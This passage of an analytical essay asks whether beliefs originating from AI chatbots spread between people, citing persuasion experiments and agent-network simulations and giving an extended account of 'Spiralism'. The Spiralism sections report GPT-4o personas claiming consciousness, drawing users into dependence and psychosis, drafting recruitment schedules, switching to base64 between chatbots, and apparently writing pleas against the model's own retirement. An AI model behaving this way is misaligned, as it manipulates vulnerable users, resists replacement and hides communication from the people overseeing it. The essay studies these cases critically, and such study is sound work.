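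Moral philosophies don't come with scores, so people might choose whom to learn from by confidence, eloquence or apparent happiness, and someone with a bad philosophy could have all three. Or they might copy whoever is nearby, in which case the simulation suggests that a rare idea would usually get lost. The experiment doesn't show which is more realistic. In pilot studies, people couldn't learn or pass on strategies with long, exact sequences of moves. An intricate worldview that took an AI hours to explain might fail to spread for the same reason, or survive only in a much simpler form.

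Words have no score either, and they spread from an AI without anyone trying to make them spread. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues examined words that ChatGPT used far more often than people did, such as "delve", "boast" and "meticulous". Their updated data cover 824,634 podcast episodes, up to April 2026. They kept only conversations that sounded unscripted, to exclude people reading out text that ChatGPT had written.

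The estimate of what would have happened without ChatGPT combined other words whose earlier popularity had followed the same path. On science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% more common than this estimate in the second year after ChatGPT's release. The rise was about 31% on business podcasts and 32% on education podcasts, though the evidence for education podcasts is weaker. There was no rise on sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most strongly, 28 became more common.

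An experiment with 496 people helps explain how this happens. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two words for the same thing, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After a three-minute break, they described new pictures aloud. They used a given word 58% of the time if the chatbot had used it, compared with 23% if the chatbot had used the alternative. Only 3% of participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

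The word "delve" spread to podcasters because millions of people encountered it in ChatGPT, which they were using for other things. OpenAI did not intend this, so it is good evidence that an AI's habits can reach a population by accident. However, it is poor evidence about chains of persuasion, since the podcasts don't show whether speakers picked up the word from ChatGPT or from other people. Yakura and colleagues show how a widely used source could influence people who never use it directly, but only in a simulation.

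People then began to recognise "delve" as a sign of AI writing, and newer models used it less. By the end of the period, its use had fallen 15% below the estimate on science and technology podcasts and 35% below it in the general sample. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed popular. Perhaps people avoid whatever they recognise as coming from an AI and keep the rest. If so, a worldview that everyone associated with a chatbot might decline as "delve" did, while a subtler assumption could spread because nobody noticed it. But using the word "meticulous" doesn't commit anyone to a belief, and people may examine a new moral belief more carefully than a new adjective.

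### Persuasion at second hand

None of these studies measured whether people persuaded by an AI went on to persuade others. The AI persuasion experiments questioned only the people who had talked to the AI, and the network studies tracked links, lessons, game strategies and words. R for a belief from an AI conversation is therefore unknown.

The contest between AI and human persuaders allows a rough estimate of R, the number of people a believer seriously tries to convince multiplied by the share who are convinced. In that contest, 24–34% of people who started out opposed to a policy supported it after talking to a human. At that rate, a believer who had three or four such conversations would have an R of about 1, counting converts right after the conversations. But the researchers paid the listeners to take part, some listeners might have changed their answers anyway, and the human persuaders'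 effect had almost vanished when the researchers asked again months later. If only lasting converts count, R for an ordinary political opinion may be close to zero. It could be higher for a worldview, because a devoted convert would probably approach more than four people and friends may trust each other more than they trust strangers.

Users can also spread a belief by sending friends to the AI instead of persuading them themselves. The AI in the contest persuaded 48% of opponents, so if each believer sent it three opponents, R would be about 1.4, again ignoring how quickly the effect fades. However, that AI had instructions to argue for one side. An AI that only tries to please would often agree with a sceptical friend's doubts. Sending friends to the AI works best when they are already curious or half convinced, and it works only if the AI tends to lead different people to the same idea.

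Researchers have traced second-hand persuasion among AI agents, where every message leaves a record. The largest of these studies, *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), ran 4,400 simulations, each with 18 to 42 agents whose connections copied those of real Twitter users. One or two agents had instructions to argue about a policy. In each of ten rounds, the others could post, comment, repost or do nothing, and the researchers then measured how much they agreed with the policy on a scale from 0 to 1.

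When two persuaders argued opposite sides, agents tended to move towards the side whose posts they had seen more often. Over a whole run, direct posts from the persuader who opposed the policy were associated with a shift of 0.22 to 0.32 on the scale, depending on the model. That persuader's posts relayed by other agents were associated with a shift of 0.015 to 0.053, mostly about a tenth as much. The gap per post was usually narrower, and in one model a relayed post was associated with about as large a shift as a direct one. For the persuader who supported the policy, relayed posts had a clear effect in only two of the four models.

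With a single persuader, the case most like one idea spreading unopposed, the study found almost no evidence of second-hand persuasion. Most agents in the less densely connected networks moved towards the persuader's view, but the number of posts they had seen, direct or relayed, didn't reliably predict how far they moved. The simulations therefore give no usable estimate of second-hand persuasion for that case. The researchers haven't checked any of these patterns against human behaviour. The shifts from relayed posts also can't be converted into an R, because they measure how far agents moved, not how many others each agent convinced.

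Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) use the term "persuasion propagation" for an effect within a single agent rather than spread between agents. In their usage, it means the effect of persuading an agent about one topic on how it carries out a later, unrelated task. Agents that had just been given an argument about an irrelevant issue took 56% longer over web research than a comparison group and visited 16.3% more sites. Agents that were easier to persuade did not reliably show larger changes in behaviour. Opinion and action similarly diverged in the petition experiments.

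A direct test with people would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to discuss either a harmless issue or something else with an AI, then survey the volunteers' friends a few weeks later without mentioning the issue beforehand. If the friends' views moved a tenth as much as the contest participants' views did straight after talking to the AI, the effect would be about 1.3 points out of 100. If answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, a study would need about 8,500 friends in each group to have a good chance of detecting that effect. The largest persuasion experiment described earlier had nearly 77,000 participants. Surveying the friends' friends as well would show whether the effect shrinks from one step to the next, which matters more in the long run than how large it is at the first step.

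## Spiralism, a belief system that spread from chatbot conversations in 2025

No researcher has run that test on people, but something similar happened in 2025, unplanned and without a control group. ChatGPT users began posting online about a mystical force called the Spiral, which they linked to conscious AI. Many also posted instructions for getting a chatbot to produce the same ideas. As far as anyone knows, no AI company wanted this or trained a chatbot to do it, so Spiralism is the closest thing so far to a real test of Dai's worry.

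Most of the evidence comes from one software engineer, Adele Lopez. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, Lopez went through hundreds and perhaps thousands of accounts, mainly on Reddit, to see what chatbots were getting their users to do. She started out looking for psychosis but decided that most of the people she found were not psychotic. She recorded 115 cases by hand because she did not want to rely on an AI that might sabotage the work.

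GPT-4o, the model behind most of these cases, came out in May 2024, but Lopez found almost no cases that fitted the pattern before January 2025. A few appeared after that, and the number jumped at the start of April. The GPT-4o update notorious for flattering users came at the end of April, too late to explain the jump. Lopez mainly suspects an earlier update, on March 27. She also suspects a feature released on April 10 that let ChatGPT remember past chats. Users said this feature had contributed, but it came slightly too late to explain the jump unless OpenAI was already testing it on a large scale. Timing is the only evidence that either change was responsible.

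### From an awakening to a project

Lopez describes a typical course month by month, though she warns that the timing and order varied a lot. In April, a user reports that their chatbot has "awakened", meaning that it now writes as a persona, a steady character with a name, that claims to be conscious. In May, the user introduces the persona on several Reddit forums about AI sentience, with a few lines of their own followed by a long manifesto from the chatbot. User and persona call themselves a "dyad" and sign their posts together. The user posts less and less about their old interests, and the chatbot writes most of the account's comments.

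In the next stage, users take up a project. Some spread seeds, prompts of a paragraph or two that evoke a similar persona in somebody else's chatbot. Lopez tried a few of these on ChatGPT 5 and got the right sort of persona about half the time. Others make spores, files that describe a particular persona so that a user can restore it in a new chat or move it to another company's model. Users also commonly set up a website, a Discord server or a subreddit (a forum within Reddit) to share seeds and spores. Some publish manifestos about spirals, recursion and consciousness, many of them openly intended for the training data of future models. Others campaign for AI rights, especially a right to memory, because the personas describe the loss of continuity between chats as an "ache".

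By July, some users had stopped writing anything themselves. Two users would copy their chatbots' replies back and forth so that the chatbots conversed through them. In one such exchange the chatbots switched to base64, a common code that turns text into strings of letters and digits, and the users may no longer have known what they were passing on. Lopez decoded the exchange and published parts of it in *Parasitic AI*, a March 2026 article for CivAI, a nonprofit that demonstrates what AI can do. One message contained a publicity schedule of three short posts a day on X, a daily comment on Reddit and two articles a week on Medium. It also contained a plan to give recruits a one-page guide and a first task, which was to paste a prompt into several AI systems and report back.

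Chain letters last partly because they ask the reader to pass them on, and Spiralism included the same request. There is no obvious reason why an AI rewarded only for pleasing its user would add such a request. Gizmodo's *The Cult of the Chatbot Is Rising* suggests that the chatbots were probably copying cultish language from their training data, which seems plausible because many religious texts tell their readers to spread the word. Lopez points out that users often wanted to see an "awakening" and then to show it off. Neither explanation requires the chatbot to have had a plan. Lopez doesn't rule out a plan, but she thinks the behaviour most likely emerged without one.

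### Why GPT-4o, and which users

According to Lopez, GPT-4o was almost the only model that produced these personas spontaneously. Most other large models would continue a persona once a user brought it to them, and the chatbot itself often suggested moving to another model. She found hardly any cases that did not involve ChatGPT. Sycophancy may be one difference between the models, since OpenAI told CBS News that GPT-5 had cut sycophantic replies from 14.5% to under 6%. The type of conversation also seems to have mattered. TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026), which draws on a report in The Verge, traces most cases to long, personal exchanges in which users asked the chatbot about its identity or beliefs. It also cites Anthropic research in which emotional disclosures and philosophical questions of this kind moved openly available models away from their usual assistant character much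 more than conversations about coding did.

Nobody has explained why the theme is spirals, but the tendency does not come only from the movement's own posts. Lopez got similar behaviour from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model that can't have learned it from the posts of 2025 because its training data ended in August 2024. Anthropic also found that its model Claude Opus 4 drifted towards mysticism, including spirals, when it talked to itself. Some users were upset to find their private insights on other people's pages and accused those people of stealing, as one would expect if the same model had been giving many people the same idea.

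Much of what looked like contagion may therefore have come directly from GPT-4o. Guingrich and colleagues see this danger in relying on a few popular models, but it can't be the whole explanation. In the few full transcripts that Lopez found in 2025, the user had often started with a seed found online, although by 2026 she thought that most cases had started spontaneously. One commenter on her post suggested that even when there was a seed, it may only have triggered something the model was already disposed to do, in which case it would have carried very little of the belief from one person to the next.

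Lopez lists three strong predictors among the users: psychedelics or heavy cannabis use; mental illness, neurodivergence or a brain injury; and an interest in mysticism or pseudoscience. To her surprise, sexual or romantic role-play with a chatbot was not one. The users she found were otherwise varied, and included grandmothers, teenage boys, homeless addicts and successful software developers. I would be wary of calling these factors predictors, though, because she had no comparison group.

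 Plenty of people with the same habits and interests presumably talked to GPT-4o and came away with nothing stranger than a recipe.

### How many people it reached

In September 2025, Lopez guessed that there were between 2,000 and 10,000 cases, but said she was not at all confident. TechRepublic gives her estimate as about 10,000 at one point in 2025, across Reddit, Substack, LinkedIn, Discord and X. That is the top of her earlier range. It does not seem to come from a new count, and the 115 people remain the only ones anyone has counted.

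ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in this period, so her range is between one user in 400,000 and one in 80,000. NPR (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users, or about 560,000 people, show possible signs of mania or psychosis. The upper end of her range is about a fiftieth of that number.

The true number could be well outside the range, because Lopez could see only people who posted in public. One commenter noted that most people write little or nothing online, and if that were also true of those affected, there might be more than a million of them. A few thousand would be about right if the personas led nearly everyone affected to promote them publicly. Many of the accounts had previously been dormant, which supports the lower figure, but Lopez was searching for active accounts, so she would not have found people who stayed inactive.

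Press accounts often repeat that about 30% of cases led to a project. The figure comes from Lopez's article for CivAI, which gives neither the number of cases it is based on nor a definition of a project. If it refers to the 115 recorded cases, about 35 led to projects. In her original post, Lopez gave no such figure but called projects "a very consistent development", which sounds like a good deal more than 30%. The "30%-ish" in her comments under that post is the share of accounts that were newly created. The later figure is probably more careful, but it still covers people who had already chosen to post about their chatbot and were therefore much more likely than other users to start a forum about it.

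Most of the projects had almost no audience. In the comments, Lopez described subreddits with about ten subscribers, where only the founder posted and posts got one upvote or none. People rarely wrote about anyone else's persona. *A Religion With No Church* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on The Verge's report, also notes that many accounts drew little or no engagement. The Week's *Spiralism is the new cult AI users are falling into*, however, quotes Rolling Stone on believers who work "in tandem" to spread their ideas. Both accounts could be true of different parts of the movement. According to Gizmodo, Lopez rejected the word "cult" because the AI systems weren't acting together and people had organised themselves around them.

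### After GPT-4o was withdrawn

OpenAI retired GPT-4o on August 7, 2025. Many people in these communities mourned it as they would a friend or a lover. Users campaigned to get it back, and OpenAI restored it within days. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" said that GPT-4o had clearly written many of the messages asking for its return.

Lopez saw the trend cool that month, as users began to write their own comments again and went back to their old subjects. New cases still appeared, and in September the total still seemed to her to be growing, but more slowly. She reported for CivAI that about half of the accounts she tracked had stopped posting about the Spiral by March 2026.

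OpenAI retired the model for good in February 2026, and posts then dropped sharply, according to TechRepublic's account of a report in The Verge. In August 2026, Lopez said that about half of her original accounts were still active and devoted to the subject. She may have been repeating the March figure; if not, hardly anyone left between March and August. Half is high compared with the persuasion experiments, in which most of the effect disappeared within ten months. However, the experiments included everyone who had talked to the AI, while Lopez followed people who were already committed.

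Some of those who left have described how it happened. One apologised on Reddit for all their posts, saying ChatGPT had been inducing psychosis in them. Another had believed for six months that their AI might be conscious, until Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out and challenged what ChatGPT had been telling them. ChatGPT then reversed itself and wrote that it had been trying to please. Lopez thinks this confession was probably just more sycophancy. The user got a different answer from a second model, which would not have happened if all the popular models had shared the same slant.

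A related scene was still active in late 2026. Keen (2026), in *An AI Communion of Saints*, discusses a Harper's article by Sam Kestenbaum about Americans who use ChatGPT to summon spirits. They treat it as a faster Ouija board and don't think it is alive. One man in Mississippi says he had been hearing from his spirit, Verya, for years before ChatGPT existed, so in his case the chatbot did not supply the belief.

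### What the believers believed

The pseudonymous commenter nostalgebraist objected that Lopez quotes the personas at length but says little about what their users thought the text was or why they chose to post it. Someone who believes that a conscious being is in trouble, and that posting its words will help, has an ordinary reason to post them, and doing so would be misguided altruism rather than an infection. The commenter compared Lopez's post to an account of Christianity as a strange kind of text whose hosts put up large buildings to read it to each other in, with no mention of what Christians believe.

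Lopez replied that she had not wanted to psychoanalyse strangers or draw hostile attention to them. She had the impression that most of them took Spiralism at least somewhat seriously and felt hopeful about it, as early members of a new era. She attributed much of their motivation to a sense of importance that the chatbot had "seeded and reinforced". Others answered that the chatbot had more likely reinforced a feeling these people already had. Lopez maintained her main point, that the relationship can harm users even when they act freely and from good motives.

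When another commenter objected that Lopez had no data for saying most cases were clearly parasitic (in her sense, harmful to the user), she agreed that this was her own assessment, said she might have overstated it, and edited the post. In her 2026 article, she still says that most of these personas seem harmful, again without giving a count. Other commenters asked for an anonymised table of cases, or for interviews in which the researcher could be sure of talking to the human. Lopez agreed that interviews would help and said she hoped to collect data more systematically.

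The interviews matter because a post that a chatbot wrote is poor evidence of what its user believes. Some users may have been playing a game or enjoying a story. Many of the manifestos came with a modest disclaimer about the user's lack of expertise. But a believer called David told Rolling Stone (2025) by email that his companions were "sovereign beings" and not "acting out of mimicry". A commenter on Lopez's post had been through the experience personally from April to about late June, sleeping and eating little, buying piles of books on metaphysics and the occult, and publishing blog posts about an impossible theory of physics. The recovered users are probably the best evidence of sincere belief, since people who had only been playing would have had little to apologise for.

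### Spiralism and the five conditions

Adoption is the best supported of the five conditions. Some users came to believe something strange while talking with a chatbot and reorganised months of their lives around it. Some have kept it up for more than a year. Even by Lopez's highest estimate, they were a tiny share of all users.

Believers also tried to spread the belief by passing seeds to other users, and this sometimes worked. But if 30% of believers started a project and projects were the only way to recruit, each project would have had to bring in more than three new believers on average for R to reach 1. A forum with ten subscribers would reach that number only if a third of them were converts, and many had probably arrived with a persona of their own. The drop in posts after February 2026 also suggests that R was below 1 once GPT-4o was no longer producing new believers. The drop is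 not conclusive, because nobody has published monthly counts and the seeds may have worked less well on newer models.

Spiralism did not spread widely. Magazines and broadcasters told a very large audience about it in 2025 and 2026, briefly giving it the kind of hub that makes things popular on Twitter. But the coverage presented it as a curiosity or a danger, and shows no sign of having produced many converts.

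No politician, judge or head of a company is named among the believers in these accounts either. The movement came closest to power when OpenAI gave in to its customers and brought back GPT-4o, but the company did not adopt the movement's beliefs. Many of those customers had no connection to the Spiral and just liked the way GPT-4o wrote. Still, the episode shows that people attached to an AI can change what a powerful company does without converting anyone in it.

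It is hard to say whether the belief is bad. It harmed some of the people who held it, but its main moral demand is that people take the interests of AI systems seriously, which Lopez regards as a legitimate cause. The rules in the coded exchange she deciphered forbid lethal force and list the protection of children near the top. Much of the rest is too vague to guide decisions, and Lopez was unsure how far believers shared a doctrine rather than a set of images.

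Spiralism has lasted longer in AI models than among most of its followers. Lopez advised AI companies to keep Spiralist writing out of their training data so that new models would not learn it. But Gemma produced something similar without exposure to any Spiralist manifestos, so removing them would probably not be enough to prevent this.

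## Whether ideas spread like genes or viruses

Lopez called the Spiral personas parasitic, and Dai feared "a virulent memetic virus". Both borrowed from memetics, the theory that ideas copy themselves and evolve much as genes and viruses do. If the theory is right, a bad idea from an AI could become more contagious as it spread, even if it harmed the people who held it. Most scholars of cultural evolution have abandoned memetics, but not all of their reasons count against Dai's fear.

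### Ideas as copies that compete

The biologist Richard Dawkins introduced the word "meme" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). His examples included tunes, catchphrases, clothes fashions and ways of making pots. Recipes also seem to have the copying, variation and selection that evolution requires. A cook teaches a recipe to friends, the friends change it, and people keep making some versions and forget the rest. The psychologist Susan Blackmore, one of the theory's main defenders, points out in *The meme's eye view* that people meet far more ideas than they can remember, let alone pass on, so some selection is inevitable.

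Dawkins doubts that priests were clever enough to have invented the threat of hell, though it is very effective at frightening people into religious observance. He thinks the idea lasted because it makes a deep impression, and because it and the belief in God support each other. Faith works in a similar way, in his view, since a religion that admires trust without evidence discourages the questions that might weaken it. If he is right, an idea can spread easily and be hard to dislodge without anyone having designed it that way, as Dai's worry requires.

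The most distinctive claim of memetics is that an idea could do well while harming its believers, as long as they passed it on first. The lancet fluke, a tiny parasitic worm, benefits at its host's expense in a similar way. It makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a sheep may eat it. The fluke reproduces inside sheep. The philosopher Daniel Dennett treats memes as parasites too, though he thinks they are more like a simple virus than a worm.

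In *Gene and Meme*, Blackmore applies her view that ideas evolve for their own benefit to the European witch persecutions, which killed an estimated 40,000 to 50,000 people. Historians have long wondered why the torture and executions kept spreading when they caused so much suffering. On Blackmore's view, they could spread without benefiting any person. But the accused bore most of the suffering, not their accusers, so this is a doubtful case of an idea harming its carriers.

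In this literature, "harm" can also mean something as narrow as having fewer children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* discusses the classic question of why birth rates fell among Italian women in the nineteenth century, from around five children each. Whatever ideas lay behind the change spread even though they left people with fewer descendants, a result few people would call a catastrophe.

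Dawkins (1991) argues in *Viruses of the Mind* that anything virus-like can flourish only in surroundings that copy information accurately and obey the instructions in it. Cells and computers do both. He thinks brains do both less well, but their copying may still be "about as faithful as an RNA virus". His evidence is that regional accents last long enough for people to recognise them, and that most children follow their parents' religion. A chatbot meets both conditions better than a person does, because it receives a pasted prompt exactly as written and usually follows it.

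### Rebuilding instead of copying

The anthropologist Dan Sperber argues in *An Epidemiology of Representations* (2005) that people mostly don't copy ideas. A speaker's words can't express the whole of a thought, so listeners treat them as evidence of what the speaker means and work out the rest from the situation and what they already know. They end up with a thought of their own, which is usually what they wanted. Someone who watches a friend make a soufflé, for example, wants to make a good soufflé, not to reproduce the friend's gestures and mistakes.

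The same songs, dishes and ideologies last for generations, even though everyone rebuilds them. Sperber explains this by arguing that people tend to rebuild an idea in one of the forms that human minds find easy or interesting, rather than changing it at random. He calls these forms cultural attractors. Ideas about the supernatural, for example, contradict common sense in striking ways. A dragon belongs to several species at once, and a god can see what is happening on the other side of the world. The idea of a conscious being trapped inside a chatbot fits this pattern fairly well, although Sperber also stresses that most false ideas "don't stand a chance".

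Sperber had argued earlier, in *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000), that one thing can cause another very similar thing without the second inheriting from the first. One person's laugh can set off another's, for example, but the second person already knew how to laugh. The seeds that Spiralists pasted into chatbots may have worked like this, since Google's small Gemma model produced similar material without having learned from any Spiralist posts. In Sperber's terms, AI models seem to have attractors of their own, which their developers did not choose and may not know about.

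Another anthropologist, Scott Atran, argues in *The Trouble with Memes* that accurate transmission of culture "is the exception, not the rule". Atran and Norenzayan (2004) mention in *Religion's Evolutionary Landscape* that when members of one church congregation explained the Ten Commandments, other members could not consistently tell what the explanations were about. These people shared a text and a church, so a worldview that one user heard from a chatbot would probably change a great deal within a few retellings.

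Atran and Norenzayan call memetics "mind-blind" because it takes too little account of which ideas people find easy to learn and remember. Dawkins attributed the success of belief in God to its psychological appeal, but some of his colleagues objected that this left the appeal itself unexplained. The same gap matters for AI, because calling a worldview "virulent" after it has spread predicts nothing, and memetics offers no reliable way to identify such a worldview beforehand.

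People can also be moved by an idea without being able to pass it on. *Memetics is Dead but What’s the Study of Cultural Evolution Otherwise About?* (2015) illustrates this with the sacred stories of the Winnebago, a Native American people. Listeners recognise a story each time they hear it, even though the wording changes, but most couldn't tell it well themselves. Likewise, an operator who was won over by an AI after hours of conversation might remember how convincing it was but little about why.

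### Ten retellings

Suppose a doctrine has many separate points, and each point has a 90% chance of surviving any one retelling. After n retellings the surviving share is 0.9 to the power n, which is about 35% after ten retellings and about half of 1% after fifty. To keep nine-tenths of a doctrine through ten retellings, people would have to preserve about 99% of it each time. RNA viruses copy far more accurately, with roughly one error in every 10,000 to one million letters, so Dawkins's comparison seems to overstate how well people remember ideas.

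The 90% figure is invented, and real doctrines don't divide neatly into points. But the example helps us compare the ways a doctrine might avoid decay.

| How people learn the doctrine | Share left after 10 steps | Share left after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Each person hears it from one other person | 35% | 0.003% |
| A teacher also corrects four in five errors | 82% | 13% |
| People reinvent half of the missing points at each step | 83% | 83% |
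| Everyone learns it from the same text or AI model | 90% | 90% |
| Each person hears it from five others and follows the majority | 99% | 99% |

The third row is a simple version of Sperber's attractors, in which missing points come back because people would tend to think of them anyway. This is reassuring about a strange doctrine that an AI has built for one operator, since nobody would reinvent the strange parts if they were lost. It is less reassuring about a bad idea that comes naturally to people, because they would tend to restore it.

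The last row shows the main reply to Sperber and Atran, by Joseph Henrich, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson. They study gene-culture coevolution, the way genes and learned behaviour have shaped each other. *Five Misunderstandings About Cultural Evolution* (2008) accepts that people often copy badly but denies that culture needs exact copies to accumulate improvements. People learn from many others and prefer to copy what is common or what successful people do. These biases can preserve an idea across a population even when each act of learning is unreliable.

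In the example, each learner asks five people about every point and keeps it only if at least three of them give the original version. People who know a point garble it a tenth of the time. If everyone starts with the original doctrine, about 99% of people still know any given point after a hundred generations. Copying successful people can improve on the original. If a whole village imitates its best arrow-maker, most people will do slightly worse, but in a large village a few will do better by luck, and the next generation can imitate them.

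However, following the majority protects only ideas that are already common. With the same numbers, a point dies out if fewer than about 64% of people hold it at the start. So following the majority could keep a bad doctrine in place for centuries, but it would also stop most new doctrines from spreading, including nearly anything that a single user got from a chatbot.

Henrich and Boyd argued in 2002 that attractors don't eliminate selection. If strong attractors pull every version of an idea towards one of a few forms, those forms still compete, and a weak preference can decide which of them wins. Sperber has since partly moved towards this view. *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) describes culture as an evolutionary process that works by selection only in certain circumstances. Imperfect copying doesn't rule out selection either, as long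 as enough copies keep whatever makes a version spread.

### Scripture, and models that answer back

Every reader of a written text is one step from the original, however many generations have passed. But writing preserves words much better than it preserves how people use them. Hartberg and Wilson (*Sacred text as cultural genome*, 2016) compared sermons and bulletins from six American Protestant churches, three opposed to same-sex marriage and three in favour. They recorded which books of the Bible each church cited and calculated how much the churches' citations differed. A strict Baptist church in Kansas and a Congregationalist church in Maine had a difference score of 779. When they shuffled these two churches' citations at random 10,000 times, the score never went above about 150. Two of the other churches belong to the same denomination and are within ten miles of each other, but take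 opposite sides on same-sex marriage.

Hartberg and Wilson think this supports the comparison with genetics, because liver and skin cells also have the same genes but use different ones. The Bible has been passed down accurately, yet these churches still disagree on a moral question they care about a great deal. People could split in the same way over an AI's written doctrine, which would make it harder for any one bad interpretation to become dominant everywhere.

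Users of one AI model are like readers of one scripture. Each gets the worldview directly from the model, so later believers need not get a more garbled version than early ones. Users can also copy a seed exactly, although the model's response to it is less dependable. Unlike a book, a model can answer questions about the doctrine. This would keep interpretations similar if the model gave everyone the same answers, but a flattering model would tend to interpret the doctrine however each user liked.

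The arrangement also depends on the model staying available. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, all its users lost the source at once. Nobody could withdraw the Bible that way, or an AI model that people had downloaded.

### Why memetics faded

Bruce Edmonds, an editor of the *Journal of Memetics*, was sympathetic to the theory but worried that it explained nothing new. In *Three Challenges for the Survival of Memetics* (2002), he warned that unless memetics soon became more than a way of describing things, it would "be selected out". Three years later the journal closed for lack of good submissions. It had published 41 original studies, according to *Why Did Memetics Fail?* (Chvaja, 2020).

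*Memetics is Dead but What's the Study of Cultural Evolution Otherwise About?* quotes at length from the last issue, in which Edmonds distinguished a broad approach from a narrow one. The broad approach uses evolutionary models to study how behaviour and information spread, and he thought it was doing well under other names. The narrow approach depends on a close analogy between memes and genes, and he thought it had failed. In his view, its supporters had tried to explain religion and consciousness before they had evidence or detailed causal models, and had often only described familiar things in new words.

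In *Why is there still no science of memes?*, Blackmore says that research in robotics, neuroscience and animal behaviour has confirmed several key predictions of memetics, though she also considers the possibility that the theory is wrong. By 2019 she was asking whether memetics differed at all from ordinary research on cultural evolution. "If they are the same, I might as well give up on memetics!" she wrote, in a passage that Chvaja quotes.

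Chvaja blames the failure partly on the theory's origins. Dawkins had built his account of evolution around genes as distinct units, so his followers thought they needed equally distinct units of culture. They argued for years about whether memes were inside or outside people's heads. Researchers in gene-culture coevolution left such questions open and tested predictions about when learning from others is advantageous. Chvaja measures a theory's success by how many scientists accept it, which he says doesn't establish its quality. Even so, memetics has too few tested predictions for anyone to use it to judge how likely an AI's idea is to spread.

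Dennett later took a more modest position. In *Comment on Boudry* (2018), he describes memetics as a perspective within psychology, sociology and anthropology rather than a separate science. This version is hard to object to. A historian who asks how the witch persecutions spread, as well as who gained from them, may find something that others had missed. But a perspective only suggests questions to ask, and assessing Dai's worry requires numbers, such as how many people each believer convinces.

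### Vigilant listeners and idle beliefs

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks people who talk of mind viruses badly underrate how well others judge what they hear. He, Sperber and several colleagues use the term "epistemic vigilance" for the ways people check what others tell them. Listeners compare a claim with what they already believe, consider whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, and judge the reasons offered. Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that communication could not have evolved among people who believed whatever they heard, because others would have exploited them until they stopped listening. In his view, propaganda works mainly when it matches what people are already inclined to think.

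Mercier adds that many false beliefs have little effect on behaviour. In 2016 a conspiracy theory spread that a pizzeria in Washington was hiding a child-abuse ring. Polls suggested that millions of Americans believed it, but only one man is known to have gone there with a gun to free the children. Other believers left the restaurant bad reviews online, which would be a strange response if they were really convinced that children were being tortured there.

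The evidence on AI persuasion only partly supports Mercier. Most of the AI's effect on political opinions had disappeared within ten months, as he might expect. But false claims hardly made listeners more suspicious, so vigilance seems to do little against claims that people can't check on the spot. And Torres did act on his belief. Mercier's view fits better when the user then tries to convince friends who haven't spent weeks being flattered by the chatbot.

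His argument is weakest for the kind of mistake Dai had in mind. Suppose insects matter morally, but a persuasive AI convinces people that they don't. Vigilance would do little to stop this belief from spreading, because it requires no change in behavior and excuses what people already do. The fact that people seldom act on their beliefs wouldn't help either, because the harm comes from carrying on as before.

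### A test of the parasite view

A theory that works poorly in general might still work for AI personas, which look like a promising case because chatbots copy text so well. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up to Lopez's post, sets out what the biology of parasites would predict about these personas. In this account, the parasite is an underlying pattern of information that can exist in both people and models, rather than the user or the persona. A persona might therefore be sincere and kind even if the pattern behind it did harm.

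The central prediction is a trade-off between harm and spread. A parasite that takes more from its host may reproduce faster, but it has less time to do so if the host dies or withdraws. Suppose a mild belief leads each believer to convince one person every ten months and keeps them active for a year. Each believer then convinces 1.2 people on average, a number called the reproduction number, or R. A more intense belief doubles the rate, but believers burn out after four months, so R is 0.8 and the belief dies out. If each of those believers also leaves behind a website that convinces one more person, R rises to 1.8 and the belief spreads despite the burnout.

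How much harm a pattern can do and still spread should therefore depend on how it travels. On this account, personas that survive through a long private relationship should be the least harmful, because the user has to keep coming back. Personas that spread through users' public posts can do more harm, and those that spread through the training data of future models can do more still, because the user only has to upload a manifesto once. When AI systems pass a pattern directly to each other, nothing selects against harm to humans.

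*Persona Parasitology* also predicts that the personas will split into strains, each suited to one route and one kind of user. Behaviour that helps them spread should stay the same while their imagery drifts. If companies suppress them, versions that evade the suppression should appear within months. The author says the parasite view would not be much use for prediction if the personas still looked much the same in late 2026, or if the same ones used several routes at once.

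It is now late 2026, and the theory has not held up well so far. Nobody has published a survey of strains. In the cases Lopez described in 2025, the same user often kept up a long relationship with a persona, posted seeds and wrote manifestos for future training data. This mixing of routes was supposed to count against the theory. No wave of better-disguised successors has been recorded since OpenAI permanently retired GPT-4o. The theory's author had warned that a small population might need longer to split into strains, and that the replacement of old models might wipe out many lineages, which could explain some of this. As for the trade-off itself, Lopez could study only people who posted in public, so nobody knows whether users with purely private personas came to less harm.

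One commenter on *Persona Parasitology* proposed a simpler explanation. Vaguely spiritual language makes up a decent share of training data, and some users respond to it with extreme enthusiasm. A model trained for engagement or approval would soon learn to produce such language whenever a conversation headed that way, and then to steer susceptible users towards it. This explanation doesn't require selection among personas, and it predicts that new cases will mostly stop when the model is retired, whereas a successful parasite should have moved to other models. Posts dropped sharply after GPT-4o was retired, which fits the commenter's explanation better, though the seeds sometimes worked on other models.

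### Harm that costs the believer nothing

Without memetics, there is little reason to think of ideas as agents with their own interests, or to expect an idea that no human mind could resist. Dai's phrase suggests both, but his argument requires only that some ideas spread better than others and that the harm they do doesn't stop them from spreading. The evidence on chain letters, health advice and petitions already shows the first of these.

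Harm limits the spread of an idea only if it affects believers soon enough to interfere with recruiting. Dawkins made a similar point about computer viruses. One that wrecks every machine immediately won't spread far, but one that waits for a certain date can spread first and then do any amount of damage. Delusions like Torres's resemble the first kind, because they tend to isolate the people who have them. A mistaken moral belief whose victims are insects, or people not yet born, doesn't harm its believers. They would stay healthy, sociable and persuasive, so the trade-off that holds back the most destructive parasites would not hold back the belief.

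## How often new ideologies have spread widely

Cohen suggested using history to judge the chance that a virulent meme would entrench absurd values among the powerful, but he gave no figures. His one example, in the comments on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, was Christianity, which he thought was neither virulent enough nor bad enough to qualify.

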